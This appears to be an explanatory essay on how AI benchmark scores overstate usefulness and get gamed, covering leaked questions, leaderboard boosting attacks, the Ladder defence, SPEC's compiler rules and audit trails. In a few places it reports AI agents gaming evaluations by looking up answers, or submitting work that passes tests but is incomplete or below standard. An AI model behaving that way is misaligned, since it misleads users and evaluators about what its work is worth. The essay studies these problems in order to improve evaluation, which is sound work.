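Astra may be better at answering easy visual questions and Fable 5.2 better at long office tasks. If so, even completely honest testing would not produce a single correct ranking of the two.

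The way Kelly and colleagues selected questions may also have affected the order. They kept an original question only if at least one of five older models failed it, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This would be a sampling problem rather than gaming, and it would put the researchers' own company at a disadvantage. Astra's 92.4% also doesn't estimate its reliability on easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for easy questions that models get wrong.

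### Code that passes the tests

The maintainers of a software project consider more than test results when they decide whether to accept a change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the projects' tests, but none was ready to accept without changes. The agents often wrote code that worked, but their own tests covered too little, their formatting broke the project's rules, or the code was poor in other ways.

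METR later asked maintainers to judge AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The estimate accounts for maintainers sometimes rejecting human-written code that had already been accepted.

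Both studies involved older agents, and a rejected change may need only a few minutes' work. But they show that even without cheating, a benchmark score can seriously overestimate the share of work a user could hand over to an agent. An agent that has never seen the official fix can write a repair that passes every test but leaves the maintainer with a file that is hard to read. SWE-bench doesn't catch this problem because it was built to check whether code works.

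### Is the progress real?

A rise in scores on one popular benchmark is weak evidence of progress. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that improvements on that benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. Improvements on new questions and on work that people judge are better evidence.

*Humanity's First Exam* is useful here because its questions were new and most remain private. Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 49.7%, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. Developers may have worked on this kind of question, since embarrassing failures on easy tasks spread widely on social media, but they are unlikely to have trained on these exact questions.

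The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Better harnesses explain some of the rise, but a sixfold increase on whole projects judged by people is hard to attribute to memorised answers.

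Fable 5, which scored 78.6% on the original GDPval tasks, still failed to meet a client's standard on more than four fifths of freelance projects. Scale AI's analysis of earlier agents' failures found that 45.6% of the rejected submissions were below a professional standard, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as truncated videos, missing files or empty folders. An agent can submit incomplete work even when it has all the knowledge a benchmark tests.

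Evaluations based on real work can also understate progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff had begun to automate that step. If testers keep dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay flat while models take over more of the work.

### How much of a gap is gaming?

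A model can disappoint its users for all of these reasons at once, so the total gap between its score and its usefulness is a poor measure of gaming. In an invented example, Model A scores 70% on RepairTest, but a company that buys it can use only 30% of its repairs without changes. Testers could estimate how much each reason contributes to the 40-point gap by making the test more like the job one step at a time.

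| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Passing RepairTest | 70% |
| Passing on new Python faults of the same kind and difficulty | 66% |
| Passing on new faults in several languages | 55% |
| Passing on those faults in three attempts out of three | 45% |
| Also meeting the maintainers' standards every time | 30% |

The score drops four points at the first step, which is the best evidence of leaked answers, provided the new faults are as hard as the old ones. It drops another 25 points over the last two steps, but a model from an honest developer could lose just as much there, because RepairTest gives one attempt per fault and does not grade readability.

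The 11 points lost when other languages are added are harder to explain. RepairTest covers only Python, so the model could simply find other languages harder, or its maker may have drilled it on small Python faults at the expense of everything else. If several models all lose about 11 points, the new tasks are probably just harder, whereas a much larger loss for Model A than for the others would suggest specialisation. Gaming could therefore account for four to 15 of the 40 points.

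## Defences and what they cost

Benchmark organisers can try to prevent gaming instead of measuring it afterwards. They can give developers less feedback, hide the questions, replace them regularly, punish cheating or let outsiders check the results. All of these help to some extent, but most make the benchmark less useful in some other way.

### How a hidden test wears out

A developer can overfit a test it has never seen if it can submit answers repeatedly and learn its score each time. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about half the answers right, but some do slightly better by luck. The competitor throws away every list that scored below 50% and combines the rest by majority vote, question by question. The surviving lists average only 50.6%, but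 their small advantages add up, and the combined list scores about 61%, although it would still score 50% on new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calls this the boosting attack and proves that its gain grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden answers. A team can do something similar unintentionally by keeping every change that happens to raise its score. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, and it rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack. It protects the prize money by using separate answers for the final ranking, but most AI leaderboards have no closing date and therefore no final ranking.

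### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, posts a new score only when a submission is clearly better than the team's previous best. The organiser picks a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Measure the submission's error rate on the hidden test.
2. If it is lower than the team's posted error rate by more than $\eta$, post the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
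3. Otherwise, post the old rate again.

The table follows one team through five submissions with a step size of one point.

| Submission | Error rate on the hidden test | Posted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 28% |

The team can't tell whether its second submission was slightly better than its first or much worse. Someone trying the boosting attack would get the same reply to almost all of the 1,000 random lists, so they would have very little to combine.

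Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the posted error rate will very probably stay close to the true error rate of the team's best submission. The difference is at most a constant multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3} .$$

The proof depends on how little the Ladder reveals. With a one-point step, the posted rate can change only about 100 times, even with a million submissions, so the bound grows very slowly as submissions increase. With 4,000 hidden answers, increasing random submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises the boosting attack's gain on an ordinary leaderboard from about four points to 31, but raises the Ladder's bound by only 11%.

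The bound is too loose to be very useful for a test of this size. If the constant is 1, it allows an error of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions, which is more than the boosting attack gains. The Ladder did much better than the bound guarantees in an experiment with 4,000 hidden answers, even though Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to exploit it. The error in the posted score was no larger than the error expected for the luckiest random list, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

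They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. Within the top ten, the Ladder swapped two entries in the final ranking and moved three by one or two places in the public one. Teams had barely overfitted, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting, but not that it would have improved this contest.

The main drawback of the Ladder is that it hides small but real improvements. If the team in the table had truly cut its error rate from 30.2% to 29.4%, it would have seen no change and might have abandoned a good idea. Blum and Hardt's experiments used a version that automatically sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. A larger test would allow a smaller margin, but halving the error in the original bound takes about eight times as much data. *Climbing a shaky ladder*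 (Hardt, 2017) reduced that to between five and six times by adding randomness to the algorithm.

A team can also get round the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. More fundamentally, the Ladder works only if the organiser controls the grading, so it can't protect SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can download and use to score as many versions of a model as they like in private.

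Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may unknowingly follow something like the Ladder by reacting only to clear improvements over the previous best. That could help explain why the ranking of models on ImageNet changed so little when they were tested on new photographs.

### Leaderboards with several scores

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Many AI leaderboards show a score for each subject as well as an average, so that a law firm and an engineering company can choose different models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that publishing these extra scores makes a hidden test become unreliable sooner.

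Suppose the first model submitted gets every mathematics question right and every law question wrong, and the second does the reverse. A Ladder that tracks only mathematics would reveal nothing about the second model. If the leaderboard also serves a law firm, it has to report the second model as the new leader in law. Other users may weight the two subjects differently, and each weighting gives another submission a chance to take the lead and reveal something about the hidden answers.

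Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test must be, in the worst case, to report the best score accurately under every weighting of the criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from a thousand submissions to a million roughly doubles it. If the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and the same increase multiplies it by about 32. Announcing the best model without any scores does not remove this problem.

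They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker picks two good models with different weaknesses and builds thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to choose which model answers each question. The attacker submits the routers, keeps those that the leaderboard reports as improvements, and combines them by majority vote.

Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. The first reveals a router's overall score only if it sets a new record. The second reveals its scores on every task, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the questions used for feedback but not on a held-out set.

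| Benchmark | Task scores revealed | Only overall records revealed |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials, so every such win was false. The second column shows that reporting only new records is not enough protection on its own. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point reduced false wins to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall records. But larger margins can hide real improvements, as they do in the original Ladder.

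Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a submission's scores only if they beat all earlier ones by a margin under at least one weighting of the criteria. It adds random noise to the scores before publishing them. This limits what each submission reveals, but the test must still be much larger when there are many criteria.

These attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than the 27 private versions of Meta's models found on Arena. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Developers use subject scores to decide what to improve, but they usually respond by training a better model, which, unlike random routing, can produce real gains.

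### A test that developers can't predict

Limiting feedback protects the specific questions in a test, but developers can still specialise in the kinds of question it contains. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator, who wants models to be good at everything society needs, and a developer, who wants a high score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model, and finally the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the result.

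Suppose RepairTest's organisers have only Python faults, while many users also need repairs in Java and COBOL. If the organisers publish their tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving at Java or COBOL. Truong and colleagues prove that this problem affects any fixed, published test that omits some of the tasks in the full set. However the evaluator calculates the score, in some situations the developer's best strategy will not be the best one for society.

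Suppose the organisers keep the tasks secret and draw one at random. The developer doesn't know that all the tasks are in Python. If it thinks Java and COBOL are equally likely to appear, its best strategy is to prepare for all three. The organisers have then encouraged the developer to build skills they can't test, because it overestimated how much the test covers.

How well a private test works depends on what the developer expects it to contain. A developer that expects only Python tasks will train for Python, whether or not the test is private. The result is best for society when the developer knows about every relevant task and expects each to appear about as often as people need it. Large AI companies may nearly know what users need, since they see how customers use their models, but outsiders can't easily find out what those companies expect a private test to contain.

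The advantage also fades as the evaluator repeats the test. In the model, the developer sees the tasks used in each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Let $F$ be the number of tasks in all, $m$ the number seen so far, and $B$ the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. If the developer starts with an accurate view of what people need, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{4Bm}{m+F} ,$$

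where $\Delta$ is how far its model falls short of the best one it could have built for society, in average score across all the tasks people need.

Suppose there are 12,000 possible tasks and $B$ is 40 points. The table gives the bound when the evaluator uses 100 tasks a month and when it uses 25.

| Months of testing | 100 tasks a month | 25 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
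| 12 | 14.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 40 points | 12.3 points |

After 40 months at 100 tasks a month, the developer has seen a third of all the tasks, and the bound has reached 40 points. The loss can never exceed $B$, so beyond that point the bound gives no protection. The actual loss could be much smaller, because the formula gives only a maximum.

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. If a model passes half of the tasks, the standard error of its score is five points with 100 tasks and ten with 25. A buyer comparing two models in the same month might not be able to tell which is better with only 25 tasks.

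The evaluator can also counter the leak by finding out what its test omits and adding it. RepairTest's organisers, for example, could learn from user complaints and coverage reviews that they need Java faults. Truong and colleagues simulated this approach with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The loss kept growing without corrections, but with regular ones it rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the developer saw many tasks in each round and the evaluator rarely corrected the mix. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default. The simulation used an idealised developer, so it supports the model's logic but doesn't estimate how real companies would behave.

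### Who holds the questions

Secrecy makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't include it in their model. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the 731 public tasks. If the hidden tasks have the same faults, readers have to rely on Scale AI to find them.

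Whoever holds the questions could also favour a developer or sell it access. Scale AI sells training data to AI companies, and its founder now runs a laboratory at Meta. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of it, which shows that a "private" benchmark can be hidden from the public and from rivals but still be open to one of the companies being ranked.

Even an honest evaluator may have to reveal the questions to the company whose model is being tested. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually runs its model on servers it controls, so it receives every question a tester sends. It can promise not to keep the questions, but outsiders can't easily confirm that it has deleted them.

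ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the ARC series, limits the damage from leaks by dividing its tasks into sets. Developers can practise on the public tasks. ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts that those questions may leak. It keeps a third set for contest entries that run without internet access. This set is much better protected, but it excludes models whose owners won't hand over a copy, including the best-known commercial ones.

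### New questions every month

Another defence is to replace the questions before they spread. LiveBench draws new ones from recent sources every month. According to Ganhotra, LiveCodeBench collects coding problems in time-stamped windows, so testers can count only those too new for a model to have memorised.

New questions of the same kind don't prevent specialisation. If LiveCodeBench keeps using competition problems, developers can keep practising on competition problems, even though each month's questions are new. In Truong and colleagues' model, it helps to change the mix of tasks to cover what the test has missed, not just to replace the questions. New questions don't stop the boosting attack either, because the attack on LiveBench worked on a single version of the benchmark, before any new questions could expose the false winner.

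Changing the questions also makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose Model A scored 70% on January's version of a test and Model B scores 74% on June's. The organisers retest an older model, C, and its score rises from 62% in January to 68% in June. Since C hasn't changed, June's questions are probably about six points easier for it. Subtracting six points from B's score gives 68%, slightly below A's.

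This adjustment is only approximate. If each version has 300 questions, the standard error of C's six-point rise is about four points. C may also have memorised some of January's questions, in which case June's version is even easier than it seems. The best solution is to run A and B on the same new questions, but that costs money every month and becomes impossible once a company withdraws an old model. The organisers could instead keep some questions in every version to link the scores, but those questions would have more time to leak.

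Frequent renewal is also a lot of work. HELM, which supplied two of the benchmarks in the attack above, has added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers have produced hundreds every year. Collecting questions automatically from real projects is faster, but broken tasks can get in if organisers don't check each one carefully, as happened with SWE-bench.

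### SPEC's rules for computer makers

Organisers can also forbid gaming and publicly name those who do it. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit whose members include major chip and computer makers, has detailed rules for this. Its CPU benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs programs taken from real applications. The latest version, released in May 2026, has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 (SPEC, 2026).

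Companies run SPEC's tests themselves. SPEC gives them the programs as source code, and they choose a compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can make all kinds of programs faster, which benefits customers. But a compiler can also include shortcuts that work only on SPEC's programs, and SPEC bans these as "benchmark specials".

Under SPEC's current rules, a shortcut is a benchmark special if it recognises SPEC's programs by name, as the phone makers' firmware recognised benchmark apps, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A shortcut is acceptable if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with it and the median of ten without it. If a shortcut fits both descriptions or neither, SPEC uses more subjective criteria, such as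 whether it would reasonably apply to real programs.

The 1.75% test resembles the earlier measure of transfer for practice questions, but it doesn't compare the gain on real programs with the gain on the benchmark. A shortcut that made one of SPEC's programs 50% faster and an ordinary program 2% faster could pass. SPEC therefore permits a lot of tuning for its tests. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* notes that scores tend to rise soon after a new version appears, as compiler developers work on it within the rules.

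Companies must also publish a "base" score, using one set of compiler settings for all the programs in a suite. They can add a "peak" score with settings chosen separately for each program. Customers must be able to buy the system and reproduce the result. If a company publicises a score, any SPEC member can request the full test file. The company must provide it within ten working days, and the file then becomes public.

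SPEC assumes that testers are honest, and its members, rather than an independent auditor, review results before SPEC publishes them on its website. Companies may publish elsewhere without this review, but SPEC's licence still requires them to follow the rules or label the score as an estimate. The system relies on competitors, who have the expertise and the motive to check each other's work.

### The Intel compiler

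The best-known recent use of these rules came in early 2024, when SPEC ruled against a shortcut in Intel's compiler. The compiler sped up one program, an XML converter called xalancbmk, by using what SPEC called "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC added a note to the affected results and said it would not publish any more results that used the shortcut.

Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600 affected results, while ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports more than 2,500. The text of SPEC's note gives no total. Most of the results were for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors.

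Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the shortcut could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, so one program alone would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to produce that gain. ServeTheHome compared an affected result with one from a newer, faster processor tested with a later compiler that lacked the shortcut. The newer processor did better on nine of the ten programs but clearly worse on xalancbmk. The servers came from different makers, so this wasn't a controlled test, but the xalancbmk result is hard to explain without the shortcut.

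News reports said that SPEC had invalidated the results, but SPEC left them in its database for historical reference. The notes also appeared on the results of companies that had merely used Intel's compiler, such as Lenovo's in SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023). ServeTheHome points out that by the time of the penalty, Intel had already removed the shortcut from the compiler used for its next generation of processors. Customers who had relied on the earlier scores may have bought their servers long before the notes appeared.

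### Weaker penalties in AI

AI benchmarks have nothing as comprehensive as SPEC's rules. Arena can remove a model that differs from the one its developer releases, but it allows developers to test many versions and publish the best. When OpenAI found leaked answers and broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it abandoned the benchmark but did not withdraw any company's score, and it had no power to make its rivals withdraw theirs. Anyone can run a benchmark that is freely available online and put the result in a launch post.

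AI benchmark organisers could adopt some of SPEC's rules fairly easily. They could require a score from one common harness alongside any score from the developer's own, which is how ARC Prize presented GPT-6 Astra's results. They could require that customers can buy the tested model with the same settings. A benchmark's licence could also require any developer that advertises a score to give competitors the full record of the test on request.

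SPEC's ban on benchmark specials would be much harder to enforce for AI models. SPEC can ask a company to turn off a compiler shortcut and rerun the program, but a developer can't turn off what its model has learned. Investigators would usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a large drop in scores on new questions, for which the developer could offer an innocent explanation.

Open test records would deter gaming mainly by making it more likely to be exposed. They would work best against agents that look up answers, because the record shows what the agent did, and worst against memorised answers, which may leave no trace. Small developers might find the record-keeping a burden, and a company might refuse to release transcripts that reveal how its product works.

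### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes disclosure instead of punishment, with the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With every score, publishers would explain how people had reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they had removed. Publishers would also list any requirements that the tests check but the instructions omit, describe the steps taken to prevent leaks, and state how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, publishers would give a second score for those alone.

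If a model that scores 80% overall gets 78% on the clean tasks, the problem hardly matters, but if it gets 60%, a buyer may want a different model. Other developers' models would need clean-task scores too, or the company that disclosed most honestly would look worst.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for internal benchmarks. Cursor, for example, promoted its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026 with results on its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't check. An audit trail would at least describe how Cursor chose the tasks, though readers would still have to trust the description.

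Audits take a lot of labour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each flagged task. If each review took an hour, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to do them all. OpenAI says AI agents now make such checks cheaper, but the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in only 74% of cases. If OpenAI published its verdict on every task, other researchers could examine the disputed ones.

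A test with a complete audit trail cannot stay private, because the trail would reveal the questions. Organisers can partly avoid this by publishing each set of questions once they stop using it. Outsiders could then check old scores in full, but only after companies had already used those scores to sell their models. Organisers could also let an independent auditor inspect the hidden questions and publish only its conclusions, but they would need to find an auditor that readers trust.

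### Outside testers

An independent tester can run every model on the same questions with the same harness, and has no product to promote. Epoch AI's test of o3 on FrontierMath, for example, gave buyers a score for the version they could use.

Testing is expensive, and AI companies are the most willing to pay for it. Arena and Epoch AI have both taken money from developers whose models they test. This is a good reason for evaluators to disclose who pays them and what they have promised those funders, including any right a developer has to see questions or keep results private. The payments don't show that a developer bought a better score.

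Government bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AISI don't need the companies' money, but they need access to test a model before its release or without its usual safeguards. A developer that dislikes their reports may be less willing to grant it. Testers who wait for the public release avoid this pressure, but by then the launch scores have appeared in the news. They may also lack the settings used to get those scores, as with Muse Spark 1.3's "max" mode.

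Competitors have the money and the motive to investigate, as Cohere did with Arena and Datacurve with SWE-Bench Pro. They also have reasons to exaggerate, so other people need to be able to check their work. Arena could find errors in the Cohere study because the researchers had published their methods and figures. They then corrected some of the errors.
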